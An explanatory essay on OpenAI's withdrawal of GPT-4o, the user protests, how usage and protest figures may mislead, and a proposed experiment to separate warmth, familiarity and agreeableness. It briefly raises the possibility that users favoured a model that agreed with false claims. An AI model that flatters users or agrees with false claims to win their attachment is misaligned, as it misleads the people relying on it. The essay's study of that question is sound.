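OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. OpenAI said it knew the loss would frustrate some people but wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. Only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o, according to company figures in Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*.

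The measured figure of 0.1 per cent understates demand for GPT-4o, because only paying users could choose it and GPT-5.2 was the default. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose it. Lopez cites an estimate that GPT-4o handled 65 per cent of queries before August 2025. Much of the fall since then is probably due to the change of default.

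The protests have the opposite bias, because people who were happy to switch had little reason to post. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the August withdrawal. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, citing an article in Wired, reports that more than 33 per cent of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22 per cent described it as a companion. National Herald gives these figures as shares of users, but Lai counted posts, and one person can write several.

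The protests kept GPT-4o available for another six months. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o also led it to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to give users more control over the models' tone. These models may therefore have inherited parts of GPT-4o's manner, even though GPT-4o was retired.

It is less clear whether users were selecting for agreeableness. Some described GPT-4o as more affectionate and understanding than its successors, and one complained that GPT-5.2 was patronising and kept trying to calm things down. But people had formed habits and shared memories with GPT-4o over many months. One post mourned a friend who "remembered the little things". Many fans also preferred the chat version to the one that remained available to developers, so they evidently cared about the model's particular manner and not just its name. They could have valued that manner for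 its warmth or because they were used to it.

An experiment could separate these explanations. People who had never used GPT-4o would talk to it and to a newer model for several weeks without knowing which was which. If they also preferred GPT-4o, familiarity could not fully explain the preference. Researchers would then need to vary warmth and agreement with false claims separately. To measure attachment, they could replace a blunt assistant that people had used for months and see whether its users objected as strongly as GPT-4o's users did.

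There is limited time to make such a comparison. OpenAI planned to stop offering the earliest developer version of GPT-4o on 23 October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The remaining versions are due to be withdrawn on 14 January 2027, according to *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) on the technology and marketing site Digital Matters, but that date would need checking against OpenAI's own notice. On 7 October, one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the parameters of retired models. If it did so for the chat version of GPT-4o, researchers could still run the test after the shutdown.
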